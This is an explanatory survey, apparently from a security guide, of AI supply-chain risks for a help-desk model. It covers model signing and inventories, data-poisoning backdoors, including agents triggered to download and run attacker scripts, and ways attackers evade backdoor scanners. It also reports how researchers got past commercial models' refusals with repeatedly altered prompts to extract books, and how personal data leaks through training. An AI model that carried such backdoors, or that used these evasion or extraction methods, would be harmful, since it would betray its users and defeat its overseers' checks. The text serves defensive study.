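*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard model-signing format of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher's software hashes each of the model's files, lists the results and signs the list with the publisher's private key. It stores the list and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The shop's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a listed file, even the configuration.

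Publishers can sign models with their company's existing certificates, a plain key pair or Sigstore, a service that lets them sign by logging in to an account they already have instead of guarding a key for years. To verify a Sigstore signature, the shop specifies whose identity it expects. The attacker who took over DentalAI's name could sign the altered model under a different identity, and a check that accepted any valid signature would let it through. The shop should therefore record the right signer when it first reviews a model, using a source other than the model's own page. Checking the signer won't detect hidden behaviour in a model that the right signer published.

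Adoption of model signing was still limited in 2026. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. In July 2026, on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, described work with Kaggle. Kaggle's upload software signs a model, and its servers verify the signature. Maruseac hopes that loading libraries such as PyTorch will one day reject models whose signatures fail verification. Until then, users who don't trust the hub have to verify signatures themselves.

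Few developers seem to check where their models come from. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that a commercial scanning service had flagged as unsafe. Open-source projects on GitHub referred to 3,757 of them. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns included checking provenance. This sample probably makes developers look more careless than they are, because a team that checks its models is less likely to use a flagged one. A company may also verify a model once, when downloading it, and leave no trace in its code.

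Signed provenance is further behind. In the current format, each signature file holds only one claim, so a publisher needs another file for each additional claim, such as that model B is a compressed version of model A or that a model achieved a certain test score. Maruseac expects a model with a long history to end up with a few weight files and tens of signature files. OpenSSF is working on a single file for all such claims and wants to extend signing to datasets and the instruction files that agents use.

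### Bills of materials for models

The two main formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for AI. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model". *Minimum Elements*, a proposal for a tool that checks inventories, puts the training method in the component's model card and lists each training dataset as a separate component of type "data". SPDX has had separate sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0, and records connections between items as named relationships, such as "trained on".

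The formats leave most of these fields optional, so governments have begun to recommend which ones to fill in. CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models and the data they depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements, which CISA, six other national agencies and the European Commission issued jointly. The elements fall into seven groups: the inventory itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance indicators.

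For each model, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for details including the producer, version, licence, training method and lineage (the models it was made from). It also asks for a hash, such as a hash of the weights, which fills the gap in CISA's general list. For each dataset, it asks for a hash, the origin, the licence and whether the contents are sensitive. The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

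Under the G7 list, the inventory's author should sign it, but may have copied the entries from a model's web page. None of the listed elements records whether anyone checked an entry.

### The inventory of one fine-tuned model

Suppose the shop adopts a model that an outside company fine-tuned for customer service. The company took an openly published base model and trained an adapter for it on two datasets, a public collection of customer-service conversations and its own private collection.

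The adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged. For each table of weights *W* that it applies to, it stores two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, and the model calculates with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows together contain about 131,000.

The G7 list has no separate element for adapters, so the inventory treats the adapter as a second model derived from the first.

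| Entry | What the inventory records | What the shop can verify | What rests on the publisher's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer, version, licence, hash of the weights | The hash matches the developer's release, and the signature is valid if there is one | How the developer trained it |
| Adapter | Company, version, training method, hash | The hash and any signature match | That the training method is as described |
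| Link from adapter to base model | "Derived from" the base model | The table sizes fit, and the pair works as advertised | That the company trained the adapter on this exact version |
| Public dataset | Origin, licence, hash | The hash matches the public copy | How its creators collected it |
| Private dataset | Description, sensitivity, hash | Nothing without access to the data | What it contains, and the right to use it |
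| Link from datasets to adapter | "Trained on" both datasets | Almost nothing | That the company used both datasets, unaltered, and no others |

The shop can check most of the files but very little of their history. The hash of the private dataset is still useful because it commits the company to particular contents. In a later dispute, an auditor with access to the data can use the hash to check whether it is the dataset the company declared.

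Publishers often merge an adapter into the base model and release the result as one set of weights. The hash of the merged weights doesn't match anything the base model's developer published. The shop can still test the claim about the base model by subtracting the original weights from the merged ones. In this example, each table of differences should be the product of two tables as narrow as *B* and *A*, apart from rounding errors. If it isn't, the company's description is wrong. Few teams will run this test, and it is easier to ask for the adapter as a separate file. Neither method reveals which data the company used.

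Lineage on the hub itself depends on the same kind of trust. Nguyen and colleagues used a tag in which publishers name their base model to find 419 models fine-tuned from the flagged ones. The count excludes models whose publishers left the tag out.

A training service could provide better evidence by signing a record of the base model, datasets and settings as it runs the job. The shop would then have to trust the service instead of the company's own account. Maruseac would like to load such records into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on each other. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, a team could list every model trained on it. The shop can already search its existing inventories this way, but finding nothing only means that no publisher declared the dataset.

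## A backdoor planted with 250 documents

A publisher who honestly declares every dataset can still release a sabotaged model, because someone else may have tampered with the data. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker often wants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters or a particular name. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so the publisher may never notice the backdoor.

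Researchers used to measure these attacks by the share of the training data an attacker controls, often 0.1%. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because 0.1% of their training text is more than most attackers could write and place. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share.

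### The experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

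Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on these documents could learn to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers chose this fairly harmless behaviour because they could measure it as soon as the first stage of training (pretraining) ended. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests shows up only after the model has learned to follow requests.

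The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before. Picking each token at random from 50 equally likely ones would give a perplexity of about 50. Each model continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

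The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share of the largest training set was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%, about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model on its usual 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035%. The share fell by a factor of more than 20 and the backdoor worked about equally well.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.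 The second experiment is closer to the help desk's situation, because the shop might fine-tune a model but would never pretrain one.

### What later training does to a backdoor

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, measured straight after pretraining in models much smaller than the leading ones. Before release, developers also put a model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions as an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives post-training. When they continued training the German-switching models on clean text, that backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain why.

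A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included post-training. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used clean post-training data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored agent issued a command to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without altering the model again.

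Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in that company's own requests without the attacker's help. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.

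| Model size (parameters) | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Post-training barely affected the strongest backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. Success also rose with model size. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes up to 4 billion parameters are weak evidence for that. The success rates also count an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works, which overstates its reliability for an attacker who gets only one try.

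The experiment needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. A share of 0.1% came to about 500,000. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 in a single training run, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. So 250 is not a general threshold, and a backdoor that makes an agent act seems to need more documents than one that produces gibberish. Even a 1.4% success rate could be enough for an attacker if thousands of companies run the agent.

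### How poisoned text gets into a corpus

Developers collect most pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. That share is well over a thousand times what the 250 documents made up in the largest training set. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but a dataset built from a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page at the time, so an attacker who knows when the snapshot happens can edit the page just before.

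Pages can also change after someone has checked them. Many public datasets, especially image collections, are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. The curator may have seen a harmless page, but a team that downloads it two years later may get different content. An attacker can cause this by buying expired domains that are still on the list. This attack is called split-view poisoning. It resembles the takeover of abandoned model names on Hugging Face, where an attacker also gains control of an address that other people's code still uses.

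As a direct defence, the curator can publish a hash of every item along with its address, so that a downloader can reject anything that has changed. This also rejects some good data, because ordinary pages change all the time, with a new advertisement or a corrected date. Where copyright allows, the curator can avoid this problem by distributing the text itself. Neither measure helps if the page was already poisoned when the curator indexed it. A curator can guard against badly timed Wikipedia edits by using only revisions that have stood for some days.

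Reading a sample of the corpus is almost useless for finding the poisoned documents at this scale. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest training set in the experiment held about 260 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Automatic filters do better, but how much better depends on the poison. A filter for improbable text should catch most documents that end in gibberish. Removing 60% of the 250 would leave 100, which was too few for the attack to work, though the attacker could plant 625 so that 250 remained. The most effective documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment would be harder to filter because they looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a note on a software change, and stated in passing that a certain file path required a certain command. Documents that imitated a conversation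 with the agent would have been easier to filter, but they worked much worse (3.2% against 92.7% for the largest model with the company's name).

Smaller datasets are easier to defend because a team can know where each record came from. Customers wrote half the text in the shop's old tickets, so anyone who opens a few hundred tickets can get text into its fine-tuning set. The shop can cap the number of tickets it takes from one customer, remove near-duplicates, and leave out tickets from new or suspicious accounts. It can also train the model to produce only the staff's replies. The attacker then controls only the questions, which makes most backdoors much harder to plant.

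### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that mixing plenty of good data into a suspect dataset does little to dilute the problem. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can make the problem worse.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael. Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and on none of the others.

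The proposed explanation can be simplified to two unknowns. Let *a* be how strongly the model connects German with the task of writing number lists, and *b* how strongly it connects German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so the poisoned data only shows that *a* + *b* is large. Training on this data alone tends to make *a* large, and the effect then stays hidden when someone asks for a short story. Adding clean lists, which involve the same task without German, pushes *a* towards zero, so *b* has to be large. The effect can then appear in any conversation that includes the name.

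Clarke and colleagues trained another copy on the poisoned lists alone for just as many steps and saw no German, so extra training time does not explain the result. They also found the pattern in three other settings, including an image classifier. In the setting most relevant to safety, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on a task's grading under an instruction to do so. When trained on only these examples, the model gave broadly harmful answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%.

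The effect requires enough poisoned examples and a trigger that appears in them but not in the clean examples. The number lists also carry the trait only between copies of the same base model, though the other settings don't have this restriction. The effect is strongest when the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones in task and format, and adding unrelated material weakens it. Fine-tuning often combines data this similar. For example, a shop that adds its own tickets to a public collection of customer-service conversations is adding clean data of the same kind. A test of a model fine-tuned on the public collection alone might have found nothing wrong, so the team should test a model trained on the final mixture and repeat the test whenever the mixture changes.

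### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

The help desk's team usually receives only the finished weights. Most buyers look first at a model's benchmark scores, which a backdoor hardly changes. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean one. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit backdoors directly into the weights of three small models. The backdoors worked 99.2% of the time, and general capabilities stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. These results are expected, because benchmark questions don't contain the trigger.

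Guessing the trigger without any clues is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. The more promising methods use traces that training leaves in the model.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorize the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks words. The output often contains fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects the strings that recur most and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts.

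The scanner then checks strings for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes less varied, and the output differs from what the prompt would normally produce. The scanner takes the ten strings that show these signs most clearly and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the backdoor.

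The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. However, the 41 models shared the same kind of trigger and the same output, although they differed in size and training method, so testing them was much like testing one backdoor 41 times. With only 13 clean models, the absence of false alarms is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

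The method also depends on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorized. Most of the five misses happened because the trigger did not stand out in the leaked text or did not make the final ten. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by meaning, in this case an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the trigger. That test used plain sampling, not the full scanner, so it is stronger evidence against the scanner's premise than against the scanner itself. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind from the model's internals. They succeeded on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew the bad behaviour in advance.

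Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model that a provider offers only over the internet.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for triggers without running the suspect model. As in the test of a merged adapter, the method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, leaving only the changes. Khilar then calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers respond to each token in the vocabulary. If the model was fine-tuned to react to one word, those changes should respond unusually strongly to that word.

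The raw scores are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same base model amplifies many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore scores several clean fine-tuned models as well and calculates

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *s* is the token's score in the suspect, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean models. The token with the highest *z* is the candidate. In one test the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

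The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then simulated an attacker who knows the method. When the attacker excluded the layers that the method reads from the backdoor training, it still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. When the attacker also excluded some later layers and added unrelated changes, such as random noise, to all the excluded layers, the method succeeded on 0 of 16 models. Those changes had also destroyed the backdoor in four of the 16, so 0 of 12 is the fairer count. A second attacker, who penalised the telltale score during training, defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

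The two sets of results are consistent if the method mainly catches careless attackers. It is worth running for that purpose, but a clean result is weak evidence against a careful attacker. Khilar also worked with models of a few hundred million parameters and an artificial task. The method has a more basic problem with the attack that opened this section, because a backdoor planted in pretraining is already in the base model, and subtracting the base model's weights cancels it out.

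Combining detection methods helps somewhat. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of finding what fine-tuning has changed. The best, which also uses the model's weights, ranked a word that reveals the hidden behaviour among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. An attacker could evade the weight-based methods by rearranging the model's internal units. Training the model to behave like its base on ordinary text could evade methods that compare outputs, but neither trick worked against both kinds of method. Someone still has to recognise the revealing word in the list, which is easier for researchers who planted the behaviour.

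Some scanners have the opposite weakness and flag clean models as suspicious. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested one on 22 model files. It labelled four of the five backdoored files correctly, but marked the fifth and all 17 clean files as suspicious. Such a scanner can help an analyst decide which models to examine first, but it cannot clear a model for use.

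Even better scanners may never detect every backdoor. Khilar summarises proofs that, for some kinds of neural network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proofs concern attackers who construct the weights directly. An attacker who can only add documents to a training set has much less control, and their backdoor may be easier to detect.

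### What an acceptance test can certify

An acceptance test is the set of checks a model must pass before a team puts it into service. It can show that this exact file, identified by its hash, did its job on the inputs tested. If the help desk's team runs 3,000 realistic customer messages and finds no harmful reply, it can be 95% confident that the model replies harmfully to fewer than one in 1,000 such messages. That figure doesn't cover an attacker's message, because the attacker picks the one input that works instead of drawing it at random from ordinary traffic.

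For the same reason, a clean scan means only that one tool did not find the kinds of backdoor it is designed to detect. Even combined with signatures and provenance records, scans cannot prove that a model has no backdoor.

A team can still make the test more useful by running it on the complete service. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a trigger may be the name of a tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns, so a model that passes in a chat window may fail inside an agent. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that made a hidden tool call to steal credentials only when the system date was in 2026, so a test with a 2025 date would have missed it.

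The help desk's team should therefore test the model with its real instructions and tools, connected to dummy accounts, and vary the date, the language, the customer's name and the company names in the text. The team should record every tool call as well as the reply, because in an attack like SilentCall's the customer may still see a good answer. It should test again after any change to the weights, including compression to save memory.

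Since the test cannot rule out a backdoor, the service has to be safe enough even if the model has one. Hu and colleagues consider checking the agent's actions more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. The surrounding program can allow only listed commands, ask a person to confirm risky ones and run the rest in a sandbox. A backdoored model at the help desk could still write a rude or false reply, but the program would still enforce the refund limit.

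### When a team distrusts a deployed model

A warning might come from a scanner, a news report about the publisher or an unexplained refund. The team should first stop the model from acting by switching off its tools and revoking the access tokens that the surrounding program uses for them. This takes minutes, and the team can do it before knowing whether the model has a backdoor. Staff can keep answering customers by hand.

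The team should then save a copy of the exact weights, the configuration and the logs before anyone updates or deletes them. The logs are the best place to look for a trigger. An analyst can list the tool calls that the customer's request does not explain and compare the model's full context at each call. If an odd phrase or file path recurs, the team can test it on the saved copy, on an isolated machine with dummy tools.

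Retraining a suspect model on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, clean training slowly weakened one backdoor, and the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents survived full post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model against its own bad behaviour made the backdoor harder to detect. Removing the suspicious weights may also fail. When Khilar restored every weight the scan had read to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

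It is safer to replace the model with one that has a different origin, because an earlier checkpoint or another fine-tuned version of the same base model may contain the same backdoor. The team can use its inventory to avoid choosing a closely related model and to find other services that depend on the same source.

Replacing the weights may also not be enough. Matsuoka notes that an agent's stored memory, configuration or add-ons can hold the same kind of dormant instruction, which a clean model would follow. The team has to check these too, or rebuild them from backups that the agent's credentials could never reach. Before reconnecting the refund tool, the team should review past refunds and any other changes the old model made, since replacing the model does not reverse them.

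## Training text recovered from finished models

An attacker who cannot add anything to a model's training data may still be able to extract some of it. Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on, to the point that the finished model can reproduce some passages word for word. If the shop fine-tunes its help desk model on old tickets, the model might give one customer's details to another. The clearest demonstration so far used novels, where the model's output is easy to check against the original.

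### Whole books from commercial systems

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial systems: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They ran the tests in August and September 2025, mostly with books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was known from earlier work to have memorized heavily. Commercial systems are harder to extract text from than open models because their developers add training and filters to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text.

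The researchers gave each system the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request until one worked. After that, they only asked for more text, without supplying any more of the book.

To score the output, a program finds the runs of words that it shares with the book, in the same order. The program joins runs that are at most two words apart and discards any result shorter than 20 words. It then joins what remains across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

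near-verbatim recall = *m* / *B*,

where *m* is the number of matching words left and *B* is the number of words in the book. Chance can hardly explain matches of 100 words, and the score leaves out passages that a system produced in the wrong order, so it tends to be too low. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| System | Altered requests needed | Near-verbatim recall | Longest matching passage | Cost of the continuation |
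|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less. None of the four models could continue the control, a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended.

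The table's scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each and report a single run. GPT-4.1 scored low mainly because it refused to go on after the first chapter. When the researchers restarted it at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the text is missing from the weights.

Ahmed and colleagues reported their findings to the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report, and the paper mentions no reply from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its Claude app, though nothing links the removal to the findings. On 9 December the method still worked on some of the systems.

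Newer models also memorize training text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

A later study of books is less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 and reported that the models could then reproduce up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper (2026), who co-led the January study, objects in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that this score counts matches as short as five words, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries which could give away phrases from the book. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine and that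 fine-tuning can bring out memorized text that a model would otherwise refuse to produce.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorized a training passage if information about that passage is stored in its weights, which shows when the model gives the passage a much higher probability than similar text outside its training data. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorized passage. Membership inference is working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was in its training data, without necessarily recovering its contents. Membership inference can do harm by itself. For example, if a clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that the person was a patient.

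A model produces text one token at a time, so the probability of a whole passage *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ after a prompt *p* is the product

P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *p*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

A high value alone doesn't prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* using OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They gave the model 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and checked whether its continuation matched the article exactly. The next 10 tokens matched for 7.5% of the articles in its training data, but also for about 1.8% of articles written after training, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was ordinary prediction. When the match had to cover 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and at most 0.04%, which is why researchers usually require a match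 of 50 tokens, or about 37 words. A phone number is much shorter, so a test for leaked phone numbers needs a comparison with similar numbers that were not in the training data.

Much of the text a model has memorized is impractical for an attacker to extract. By the same kind of comparison, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker with 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. Such tests counted some passages as memorized even though the model's probability of generating them was 10⁻²¹ or lower. At 10⁻²¹, an attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of success. These limits apply to one way of prompting, and a better method could recover more of the text.

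### Repetition, model size and private data

A model is much less likely to reproduce text that occurs once in its training data, as most support tickets do, than text that occurs many times, such as a famous novel copied all over the web. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), an open model called Comma correctly continued 0.9% of passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5% of those that occurred at least ten times, although the second group had only 26 passages.

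A regular customer's email address, however, may appear in dozens of tickets. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, with one to 50 copies of each. They then gave the finished model the text that came just before each one and checked whether it filled in the rest. In one experiment with Gemma-2-2B, they used the same 50 values each time and recovered none of them at one copy, 36% at five copies and 90% at ten. They recovered almost nothing from Gemma-3-1B at ten copies but 61.7% at 50. The number of copies that is safe therefore depends on the model. Training went through the data up to three times, so a model could have seen a value with ten copies thirty times.

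*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker effect in German hospital records. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the researchers could extract it. They counted names that the model produced in the wrong place, so some matches were probably just common names. The training also differed, because Noor and colleagues trained their models to write out personal data as the answer, while the names in the hospital records appeared only in the input.

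Staff replies at the help desk often repeat a customer's name, address or order. If the shop defends against poisoned tickets by training the model to produce only the staff's replies, it still teaches the model to write those details.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested a situation close to the shop's. They fine-tuned models on medical and legal conversations in which invented people gave their personal details, then attacked the models knowing only a person's name. With 50 guesses per person, they recovered the right email address from Qwen2.5-7B for 15.9% of the people in the medical data. The same attack found 7.9% before fine-tuning, because many addresses are easy to guess from a name. Fine-tuning therefore roughly doubled the rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model,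 the rate rose from 5.5% to 13.2%. They almost never recovered dates of birth.

The attack relies on seeing the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. Simply sampling answers from Qwen2.5-7B found only 4.0% of the addresses. A help desk has no reason to show customers these probabilities, so the shop should switch them off in any interface outsiders can reach.

Larger models generally memorize more. When Furukawa and Oprea compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, fine-tuning lowered the share of email addresses found within five guesses by 0.6 percentage points at 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points at 7 billion and 13.8 points at 14 billion. Szep and colleagues also found that larger models revealed more names, but in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, much of this leakage was present before fine-tuning. Using a small model is not a dependable defence, since all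 the models Noor and colleagues tested had only 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### Membership tests and the people an average hides

Researchers usually summarise a membership test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) applied one of the strongest known tests to pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

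Fine-tuned models are easier to test. The method in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) averaged 0.826 on six datasets. On one of them, it identified 19.8% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. At those rates, an attacker testing a list of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data, would correctly flag about 20 people and wrongly flag 99, so only about one in six flagged people would be in the data. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) showed that pooling many documents strengthens the evidence, which makes membership tests more useful to a publisher with a large archive than to someone looking for one individual.

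Very high scores can also be misleading. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, reached an AUC of 0.97 on a common benchmark with a classifier that used only the words of the texts, not the model. The training and outside texts differed so much in wording that the classifier could separate them without any leak.

A low score can be worse, because it may hide a few people who are badly exposed. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers in its training data. Ten of them score above every outsider, and the other 9,990 are indistinguishable from outsiders. The AUC is then

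0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005.

This would appear as 0.50 in a rounded summary, suggesting that the model leaks nothing, even though an attacker could identify ten customers with certainty. Maricato therefore recommends reporting extraction for each document. Membership scores can't replace this because they barely predict which records can be extracted. When Noor and colleagues used the window-based test to predict which planted values they could extract, its AUC was only 0.544.

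The help desk's team can run such a check itself. Before fine-tuning, the team adds tickets from invented customers to the data, some once and some many times, and holds back tickets from a similar group. After fine-tuning, it tries to get the model to complete the details of customers in both groups. If the team recovers more details from the first group, the model is leaking training data. If it recovers nothing, attacks it didn't try might still work.

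### One set of weights for every user

A database checks permission each time someone asks for a record, and the shop can change that permission at any time. The program around a fine-tuned model can't do the same, because every customer's message runs through the same weights and nothing in them marks whose ticket each part came from. The shop can instruct the model not to reveal other people's details, but users may get past its refusals, as Ahmed and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

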